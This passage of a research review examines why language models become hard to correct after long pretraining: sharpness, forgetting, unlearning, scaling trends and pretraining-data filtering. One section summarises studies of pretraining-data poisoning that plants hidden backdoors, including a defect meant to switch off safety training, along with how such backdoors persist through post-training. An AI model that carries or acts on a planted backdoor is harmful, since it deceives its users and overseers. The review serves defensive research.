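Later work explains the growing fragility through sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, set out the link to side damage. By the end of a long pretraining run the slope of the loss is close to zero, so for small movements the rise depends mainly on its curvature:

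rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × sharpness × (distance moved)².

The distance is the length of the change across all the weights, and sharpness here means the curvature of the loss in the direction of that change. At a sharpness of 100, a repair that moves the weights by a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. Halving the sharpness halves this increase, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter.

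The approximation becomes unreliable when the weights move far, and can be too low or too high. Springer and colleagues found that the loss of their 30-million-parameter models rose well above the prediction as the weights moved towards their fine-tuned values. Watts and colleagues, who fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code, found that the prediction was usually too high, and that the gap widened with longer pretraining. Sharpness therefore predicts which of two models is more fragile better than it predicts how much damage a particular repair will do.

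### What happens when the learning rate falls

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, because smaller steps let the loss settle at a lower value. They also let the model settle in a sharper minimum. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the sharpness, one training step at learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than before, so training cannot stay there. This limit on h is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001. Language models train on random batches with step sizes that adapt to each weight, so the exact limit may not hold for them.

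In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this effect in the checkpoints of five language models. Calculating sharpness exactly takes too much compute at that scale, so they estimated it by adding a tiny amount of noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. On a 14-million-parameter model, where they could calculate both, the estimate closely followed the true value.

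Two of the five models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, with the rate lowered only at the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate fell. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH. The loss of general ability jumped for checkpoints saved after the pretraining rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also shifted the internal representations of earlier checkpoints by a constant amount, and those of later checkpoints by much more. If the number of tokens alone made a model fragile, the shift should have grown during the constant-rate phase as well.

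The timing suggests that the falling learning rate was the cause, but does not prove it, because developers often change the data in the same phase. OLMo 2's recipe, for example, uses a separate midtraining mixture for the final fall in the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the learning rate by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the second half. Sharpness changed in nearly the same way in both runs and even declined slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their substitute training data behaved differently, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

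The small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch complicate the explanation further. All of them ended with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained on more tokens were still more fragile. A longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, which might give sharpness more time to build up, but these experiments do not separate that effect from the effect of the extra text. The falling learning rate probably accounts for part of the fragility, and training length may well add to it.

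### Moving the weights less during a repair

The formula for the damage suggests either moving the weights less during the repair or starting with a flatter model. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can try the first by lowering the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues compared several rates on four models of about 1 billion parameters (the first two OLMo generations, Hubble and Gemma 3). At the same training loss on Anthropic-HH, models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. The runs were matched only on training loss, and Rofin and colleagues did not compare how well the models handled new instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a low rate reduces coverage.

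Another option is to make the change of data less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeats the OLMo-1B experiment with two alternatives to ordinary fine-tuning. One shifts gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, and the other mixes a fixed share of pretraining examples into the whole run. Both still performed well on the new task and suffered less from overtraining, so the harm that Springer and colleagues measured came partly from how they fine-tuned the checkpoints. But both alternatives need the original pretraining text or something close to it, which someone who downloaded only the weights may not have.

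### Pretraining a flatter model

Watts and colleagues tested three changes to pretraining, in more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The most direct is sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the training program moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the correction at that point, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards weights where the loss stays low under small changes. The extra calculation roughly doubles the compute for each step.

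The models had 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. The clearest result came from the 60-million-parameter model after 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter. Fine-tuning this model on code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and by about 0.1 after the sharpness-aware version, an 80% smaller increase at the same level of success on the new task. The advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. It remained when the base models had equal pretraining loss, so the method does more than slow training down. The advantage was smallest for fine-tuning on Tülu 3, a set of general instructions, probably because that text is closest to the pretraining data.

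The other two changes need no extra compute. Watts and colleagues found that raising the peak learning rate kept improving the balance between learning and forgetting, up to the highest rate they tried, ten times the best rate for the base model. Shortening the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls, also helped. The balance was best when this phase took up 5% of training, whereas the base model was best at 20%. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that leaving out this phase altogether gives better fine-tuned models.

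To test the sharpness-aware method on a larger model, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and applied the method only for the next 50 billion. This doubles the compute for that phase but adds a little over 1% to the total. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the resulting model lost 31% less general ability than a model given standard midtraining. The reduction was 22% for a second mathematics set and 35% for Tülu 3, but there was no improvement for a collection of texts about music.

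They also stored both models at 4 bits per weight, a common way to save memory. This rounds every weight, which changes the model without any training. The table gives scores before and after, averaged over ten benchmarks and separately for one of them, the arithmetic test GSM8K.

| Midtraining of OLMo-2-1B | Average before | Average at 4 bits | GSM8K before | GSM8K at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
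| Standard | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| Sharpness-aware | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

Watts and colleagues report this as a 40% smaller loss, measuring both models against the standard model's 43.2. About four fifths of the advantage at 4 bits comes from GSM8K, and the two models score within two points of each other on each of the other nine tests. The method clearly protected this model's arithmetic, but the average makes the protection look broader than it was.

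### Weight decay and the ability to learn

A repair also has to work, and a model might keep its old abilities because it learned little from the repair. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models learn new tasks. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a chosen setting. The usual setting is 0.1, so at a learning rate of 0.0004 each step removes 0.004% of each weight.

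They pretrained Llama 2 models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models of about 1.5 billion with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models pretrained with more weight decay than usual did better after fine-tuning. On the six reasoning tasks, the best weight decay they tried was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for the OLMo 2 model trained on 140. For that OLMo 2 model, increasing weight decay to 0.3 raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and increasing it to 1.0 raised the loss to 2.706, yet both versions did better after fine-tuning than the one with the usual weight decay.

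One of the twelve tasks resembles a behavioural repair. Han and colleagues mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions and tested the models on 100 harmful requests. More weight decay helped on this task too. But the models that learned new tasks best sometimes lost more of their earlier knowledge. At the highest weight decay, the longer-trained OLMo 2 model was also weaker before fine-tuning, with an average accuracy of 56% on five general benchmarks compared with 61%. These models were trained on 140 tokens per parameter, far below the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to decline, so the experiments do not establish whether weight decay prevents catastrophic overtraining.

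The comparisons of sharpness-aware training and weight decay kept model size and training text the same and changed only how the training program adjusted the weights. Part of the difficulty of correcting a model therefore comes from how its developers optimised it, and they can reduce that part before anyone finds a failure to correct. They may have to accept a slightly worse base model to do so, but developers usually choose settings by pretraining loss, which would rule that model out.

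## Comparisons of repair across model sizes

A larger model could be easier or harder to repair. It has more room to store a correction alongside what it has already learned, and it usually learns more from each example. It also memorizes more of its training text, so a developer may have more to remove. Researchers have measured how several aspects of repair difficulty change with model size, usually one at a time, and the trends differ in direction.

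### Learning the fix

After long training, a neural network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. This differs from forgetting, the loss of something already learned. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity in eight models of 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, repeating the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss on unseen Vietnamese text fell. They discarded each copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

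Training on the other languages helped with Vietnamese at first and later got in the way. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters began to learn it more slowly right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. All eight models eventually passed their best point. A curve fitted to these turning points gives

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can train on before its plasticity starts to decline. For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 2.8 × 10^7, so T is about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters it is about 1,800 blocks, or 9 trillion tokens.

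The exponent is below 1, so doubling the parameters multiplies the number of training tokens before the decline begins by only 1.77. A larger model trained on the same text should therefore stay plastic for longer, but its decline begins at fewer tokens per parameter, about 1,300 for the 7-billion-parameter model compared with 1,800 for the 1-billion-parameter one. If both were trained on 1,500 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that only the larger model would have started to decline.

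The predictions fit what Springer and colleagues found in OLMo models of about these two sizes, but the predicted decline for the larger model comes at roughly half the 17.5 trillion tokens that a constant ratio of tokens to parameters would give. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 10 trillion tokens, less than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

That last figure applies the formula to a model 25 times as large as any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained. Even among the eight models they did train, two lie well off the curve. The researchers also lowered the learning rate from 0.003 for the smallest model to 0.001 for the largest, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from the lower rate. The changes are also small. The 314-million-parameter model's score on Vietnamese improved by a little over 1.5% at its best, and a developer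 making an ordinary repair might not notice a loss of that size.

Loss of plasticity does not require abrupt switches between languages, which are unusual in pretraining. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages, the three smallest models they tested still lost plasticity, and again the smaller ones lost it sooner. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

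They also looked for a cause inside the networks but did not find one. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, even though its share of inactive units did not grow after the fifth cycle. All the models used the usual weight decay of 0.1, so the stronger weight decay that Han and colleagues recommend might delay the loss of plasticity.

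Learning a language from 5 billion tokens is a far larger task than correcting a fact. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied repair-sized updates, using 1 to 10,000 training samples for each. They tested 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters and compared sizes within the Llama 3 family, at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. They used one editing method, AlphaEdit, and one unlearning method, ReLearn, which they set up to replace the old fact with a new one.

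The smaller Llama models learned a change from a few samples, but their answers on other subjects got worse. The larger models needed more samples to learn an update, but their answers on other subjects stayed more consistent. This consistency indicates low side damage, not that the update would survive later training.

Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Every test question offered four answers, so random guessing would score 25%. In a separate comparison on Llama 3 8B, ten samples brought accuracy on the updated facts to 25% with editing and 16.7% with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The 16.7% score suggests that the model still tended to choose the old answers, and the 25% score doesn't show that it had learned the new ones. Meta also trained the smaller Llama models on far more tokens per parameter, so size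 isn't the only difference between the models.

Updates to specific facts reached near-perfect accuracy with few samples, while updates to broad concepts, on which many other facts depend, levelled off at a lower accuracy. Facts about history were harder to change than facts about biology, economics or physics.

### Side damage

Larger models lose less of their general knowledge in the most systematic measurements of forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and code, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. In some runs they mixed in a little of the original pretraining text. From 1,500 runs they derived a formula for the loss on pretraining text after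 fine-tuning:

L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E.

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, N the number of parameters, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and p the share of pretraining text in the mix. The constants A, B, E, α and β differ for each kind of text. The damage shrinks as N grows and increases with D, because more data means the model trains for longer before it stops improving on the new text. Mixing in pretraining text has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the model's size by 1 + B × p.

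For scientific papers, the constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 10 million fine-tuning tokens, A × D^β is about 192,000. For the smallest model, N^α is about 430,000, so the middle term is 0.45 and the loss rises by 0.51 after adding E. For the largest model, N^α is about 5.5 million, so the middle term is 0.035 and the loss rises by 0.095. If pretraining text makes up 1% of the mix, 1 + B × p is 6.44 and (1 + B × p)^α is about 4, so the middle term falls to about a quarter of its value.

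| Model | Rise in loss, no pretraining text | Rise in loss, 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.095 | 0.069 |

In the larger model, most of the remaining damage comes from the constant E, which does not shrink with size. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to fine-tuning restarting at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended on, which undoes part of the benefit of the final low-rate phase. According to the formula, a model of any size fine-tuned on this text would still lose about 0.06, so growing beyond 1.27 billion parameters could reduce the damage by at most another 0.035.

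In one run with 1% pretraining text in the mixture, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of it when it reached its best score on the new material. A developer may therefore need only a small sample of the pretraining data, although in long fine-tuning runs a small sample repeats so often that the model overfits to it. The added text had little effect on how well the models learned the new material.

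The trend reverses when forgetting is measured in compute. Bethune and colleagues found that forgetting wastes substantially more GPU-hours in larger models. The smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, but that progress had taken little compute. Late in a large model's training, a slight improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute, so a slight rise in loss wastes a great deal.

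The formula predicts the final loss with an average error of 0.49%. For a loss of 3, that is 0.015, which is negligible for a rise of 0.51 but significant for a rise of 0.095. Bethune and colleagues gave each model about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw about 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the formula cannot separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more pretraining. It also doesn't cover models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, where Springer and colleagues found growing fragility.

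Tests have given conflicting results on whether larger models forget more or less than smaller ones. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model forgot far less than the 0.5-billion-parameter one after fine-tuning on translation. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions and finds that the trade-off between gains on the new task and losses elsewhere is the same at each size. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting across several model families, except that smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports more forgetting in larger models and suggests that larger models have the advantage mainly when the new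 dataset is large.

Papers disagree even about what the older evidence shows. *RL's Razor* cites *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning* for the view that forgetting decreases as models get larger, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises the same study as finding that forgetting gets worse.

Training settings may matter more than size. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model forgot catastrophically under some settings but learned the new task about as well, with little or no forgetting, under others.

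### Damage to other facts

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the individual facts damaged by an update, which a rise in average loss does not show. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 verified facts about 100,015 entities such as cities and companies, in which two facts are linked if they share an entity. They used LoRA to teach a model a false replacement for one fact, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. The training set had 150 questions about the new fact and 500 on other matters to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Afterwards they asked the model about facts one to five links away from the replaced fact that it had answered correctly before, and counted how many answers had become wrong.

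Errors appeared at all five distances. In all four models tested, facts with popular answers went wrong most often. An answer is popular if many facts in the graph point to it, and the most popular is the United States. Updates to popular facts also tended to do more harm elsewhere, most clearly in the 9-billion-parameter model. Similar names explain little of this, since the correlation between name similarity and the chance of an error was only 0.05. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that a model can get some questions right by guessing a common answer, and an update could disturb the guess without changing any stored fact.

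Pooled results from Zhang, Wang and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that larger models show more persistent errors at long range and that the smallest model is the most resistant.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 21.3% |

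These figures combine all the distances, so errors could still fade more slowly with distance in the larger models. But the total damage rises only from the first model to the second, and the largest model has the least. The largest also comes from a different family. All four models had the same learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others.

Errors also probably do not travel along the links. In a further test on the 9-billion-parameter model, 94% of correct answers became wrong at one link from the update and 75% at five links. After a batch of 100 updates from CounterFact, a set of facts for testing edits, the same model got 90% of its previously correct answers wrong on facts that shared no entity with the updates. This looks more like a general disruption of the model's recall than an error passing from one fact to the next, because the damage reaches so far and falls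 so little with distance.

As with forgetting, rehearsing a small amount of old material helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's output on 100 popular facts, which lowered the average error rate in the 9-billion-parameter model from 79.8% to 68.0%. Using 100 random facts lowered it only to 74.7%, and most of the damage remained in both cases.

### Removing knowledge completely

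A model can stop giving an answer while keeping the information behind it. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested for this with four models of 20 to 210 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. Some biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, and from these they learned to answer questions about the other half.

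Krishnan and colleagues then ran unlearning on questions about either the frequent or the rare biographies. They tested the models by asking the questions again and by giving them the opening of a biography to complete. In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups, but the model still completed the frequent biographies correctly about 20 percentage points more often than the rare ones. Training a model to reply "I don't know" removed even less, and accuracy on completions never fell below 98% for either group.

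The gap between the two tests widened with model size, as larger models learned to stop answering the questions but kept more of the biographies. Krishnan and colleagues trained every model on the same text for the same number of passes, so a larger volume of data does not explain the difference, although the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. The unlearning used only the questions, so the larger models may have changed little beyond how they respond to questions, which would be a failure of data coverage.

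Krishnan and colleagues found that frequency also mattered in a full-sized model, OLMo-7B. They ran unlearning on facts such as capital cities and who wrote which book, after counting how often each pair of names appeared together in the model's pretraining text. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, the model lost less of the frequent facts. When it did stop stating frequent facts, it could still judge almost perfectly whether they were true.

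These results seem to conflict with those from FACTPROP, where popular facts were the easiest to damage. But the two studies measured popularity differently. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the two names in a fact occur together, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted how many facts have the same answer. FACTPROP also records only whether the model still answers one question correctly, so some of the facts it counts as lost may still be in the weights, as the biographies were. Popular facts could therefore be hard to remove deliberately even if they are easy to disrupt by accident.

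A later comparison of model sizes is more encouraging. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on questions and answers about fictitious people, then trained them to unlearn a tenth of this material. Their method lowers the probability of each token in the unwanted text until it no longer stands out from the most likely alternatives, and stops when this is true at enough positions.

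Before unlearning, larger models had memorized more. The score for repeating an answer to the original question grew as model size to the power 0.269, and the score for answering a reworded question grew as size to the power 0.111. A model ten times as large would score about 86% higher on the first measure and 29% higher on the second. After unlearning, both scores were about the same at every size, and the larger models had kept more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. The same pattern held with SimNPO, an older method that Krishnan and colleagues had also used.

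The two groups share a method, so their different conclusions more likely come from their tests. Di Gennaro and colleagues asked the models the original or reworded questions, and Krishnan and colleagues also found that models of every size stopped answering such questions. The sizes differed only on the biography test. Di Gennaro and colleagues' models had also learned the unwanted material in a recent fine-tuning run, not in pretraining. Their own method trains only a small LoRA module and leaves the original weights frozen, so removing the module would restore the unwanted knowledge.

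The trend is no clearer in models that handle both images and text. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) applies gradient ascent to two sizes of LLaVA 1.5. Afterward, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 98% on the facts it was supposed to forget. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 55% on those facts, but its score on facts about other people fell to 66%. In a second family, Qwen3-VL, the 8-billion-parameter model also forgot more than the 4-billion-parameter one and lost more of what it should have kept.

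### Defects planted in the pretraining data

The experiments so far start from a finished model. Others add bad documents to the pretraining text to test how few it takes to create a defect and whether the usual later training removes it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 bad documents were enough to plant a hidden defect in models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the bad documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, or about one in 600,000.

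Clean text did not dilute the defect. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the defect again depended on the number of bad documents rather than their share. A hidden defect appears only in circumstances that the clean text almost never covers, so hardly anything in the pretraining data contradicts it. The result therefore need not contradict the theory of elasticity, in which a small dataset has little influence in a large pool.

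When Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text alone, a similar defect slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the model had acquired it. Ordinary training can therefore weaken a defect even when nobody knows about it, but a developer could not predict when it would be gone.

Post-training does not reliably remove such defects either. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with bad documents making up 0.1% of the text. Three of the four kinds of defect still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. One of these was false or biased beliefs, such as the belief that one river is longer than another, which could appear in answers to any user who asked. The defect that did not persist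 was meant to switch off the model's safety training. Post-training included many examples of safe answers, which directly countered that defect but did not target the other three.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied general harm from bad data rather than a planted defect. They corrupted a share of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share, and both C and a were larger in larger models. A larger C means more harm, but because ε is below 1, a larger a means the harm shrinks faster as ε falls. Larger models could therefore be harmed more by heavy corruption and less by very light corruption.

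### Why the trends differ

The table lists the studies that compare sizes on a measure relevant to repair.

| Study | Sizes | Measure | Change as models get larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | 5 to 314 million | Tokens before the model learns new text more slowly | More tokens, but fewer per parameter |
| Luo and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | Samples needed before an update registers | More samples |
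| Luo and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | Consistency on other subjects after an update | Better |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Rise in loss on pretraining text | Smaller rise |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | GPU-hours lost to forgetting | More hours |
| *RL's Razor* | 3 to 14 billion | Old abilities lost for a given gain on a new task | No change |
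| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 2 to 31 billion | Correct facts that become wrong | No steady trend |
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20 to 210 million | Information left after the model stops answering | More left |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 family | Answers left after unlearning | No change |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Documents needed to plant a defect | No change |

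Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a small model has to share its capacity between old and new material, while a large one has room to learn the new material and keep most of the old. If so, this extra room could explain both why larger models show less side damage and why they retain information that unlearning was meant to remove. A larger model would then help when correcting an outdated fact but might make dangerous knowledge harder to remove.

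A similar distinction may reconcile the two results on how many examples a model needs. Luo and colleagues found that larger models need more examples to learn an update, while Souly and colleagues found that larger models need no more documents than small ones to acquire a hidden defect. Unlike a hidden defect, an update has to replace an answer the model already gives, and that answer may be harder to change in a larger model.

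The comparisons are also limited by the sizes they cover. The studies that trained their own models to measure plasticity and unlearning stop at 314 and 210 million parameters, smaller than almost any model in the comparisons of released models. A trend across such a range may flatten or reverse in larger models, as the constant E in the forgetting formula illustrates. The comparisons of released models reach tens of billions of parameters, but each covers only a few sizes, so a single unusual model can create or hide a trend. Without the 9-billion-parameter model, the FACTPROP results would show damage falling steadily with size.

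Model size is also confounded with the length of pretraining. Luo and colleagues, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues, used released models, whose developers had chosen the data. So did Ji and colleagues when they found that corrections wore off faster at first in larger Qwen models. Bethune and colleagues held tokens per parameter roughly constant, so their larger models saw more text. Krishnan and colleagues held the text constant, so their larger models saw fewer tokens per parameter. The plasticity formula favours the larger model under one of these arrangements and can favour the smaller under the other. Only Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text at a fixed model size, and they did so only for their two smallest models.

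## Pretraining experiments that compare broad with filtered data

Filtering experiments remove bad documents from the pretraining text, and the early ones concerned toxic language. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave GPT-2 the openings of 100,000 sentences from the web and rated its continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. When the opening was toxic, there was an 88% chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic. Further training on non-toxic web pages lowered this to 59%, so the model could still write such text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered the text before pretraining instead. Among their 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, those pretrained with stricter toxicity filters wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity. The strictest filter removed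 39% of the text and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average, though some of that loss may come from having less text.

A cleaner design trains two models from scratch with the same architecture and number of tokens, one on broad text and the other on the same text with a chosen topic removed. The researchers also correct a copy of the broad model after pretraining. They compare all three models on the unwanted topic and on everything else, then fine-tune them on the topic to see how quickly each learns or relearns it. Because the amount of data is fixed, any difference between the two pretrained models comes from the content. But the filter removes only one topic, so the design measures the effect of including that topic and provides little evidence about breadth in general.

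### Filtering out one topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared broad with filtered pretraining data, focusing on knowledge related to biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use virology and laboratory methods. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, about 80 per parameter.

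The filter has two stages. The first searches every pretraining document for key terms, which a language model had listed from 24,453 documents on the topic, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the collection passes this stage. In the second, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and rejects those too close to the topic. The classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training the model did. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

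O'Brien and colleagues often skipped the second stage, the classifier. In the main pretraining text, they removed every document that the term search flagged, 8.4% of the total, for both of their principal filtered models. In midtraining, they again removed every flagged document for one model (9.4%), but they used the classifier for the other and removed 5.0%. The term search alone removes many harmless documents. To keep the amount of training text equal, they trained the filtered models on a little of the remaining text twice.

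The filtered models showed no visible loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. Their knowledge of the unwanted topic was harder to measure, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

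The repaired model was the unfiltered one with circuit breaking applied. This method trains small added modules to scramble the internal activations that unwanted text produces, while keeping those for ordinary text unchanged. Before any further training, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. It was slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the model rated each answer separately.

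O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the models repaired after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the topic.

The test ended at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much training would bring the knowledge back. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at the same price. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training documents to be harder to obtain than compute, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

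Filtering pretraining data does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and supplying the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. However, fine-tuning a model and then supplying the abstract defeated every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking combined.

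The researchers also added false documents about the topic during midtraining, expecting this to work better than filtering alone. It brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false text may have made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

Using filtering to repair an existing model requires a new pretraining run. The formula 6 × N × D gives 2.3 × 10^22 operations for this run, which would take roughly 46,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $92,000 at Llama 3.1 8B's efficiency and the same price per hour. The developer also has to know what to remove before the run begins.

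### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or drop a whole page, even if only two sentences on it concern the unwanted topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter.

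Rathi and Radford labeled tokens using features that other researchers had extracted from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature activates on a particular kind of text, and 600 of them activated on medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a small classifier, which then labeled the whole pretraining set. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

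Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the loss on medical articles of their 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical tokens removed. The filtered model had used more than 7,000 times as much, a compute slowdown of more than 7,000. Training it took about 6 × (1.8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^9), or 3.9 × 10^20 operations. Dividing by 7,000 gives 5.6 × 10^16, enough to train an unfiltered model of about 21 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 1/84 its size. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30, equivalent to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters.

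The smallest model in the study has 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models below the sizes tested, though the figure of 30 does not. Tests of medical knowledge still support the general picture. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the token-filtered ones answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

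The slowdown grows with scale because unfiltered models improve faster on medical text as compute increases. Suppose the loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^−α for unfiltered models and C^−β for filtered ones, with β smaller than α. The slowdown then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − β/α).

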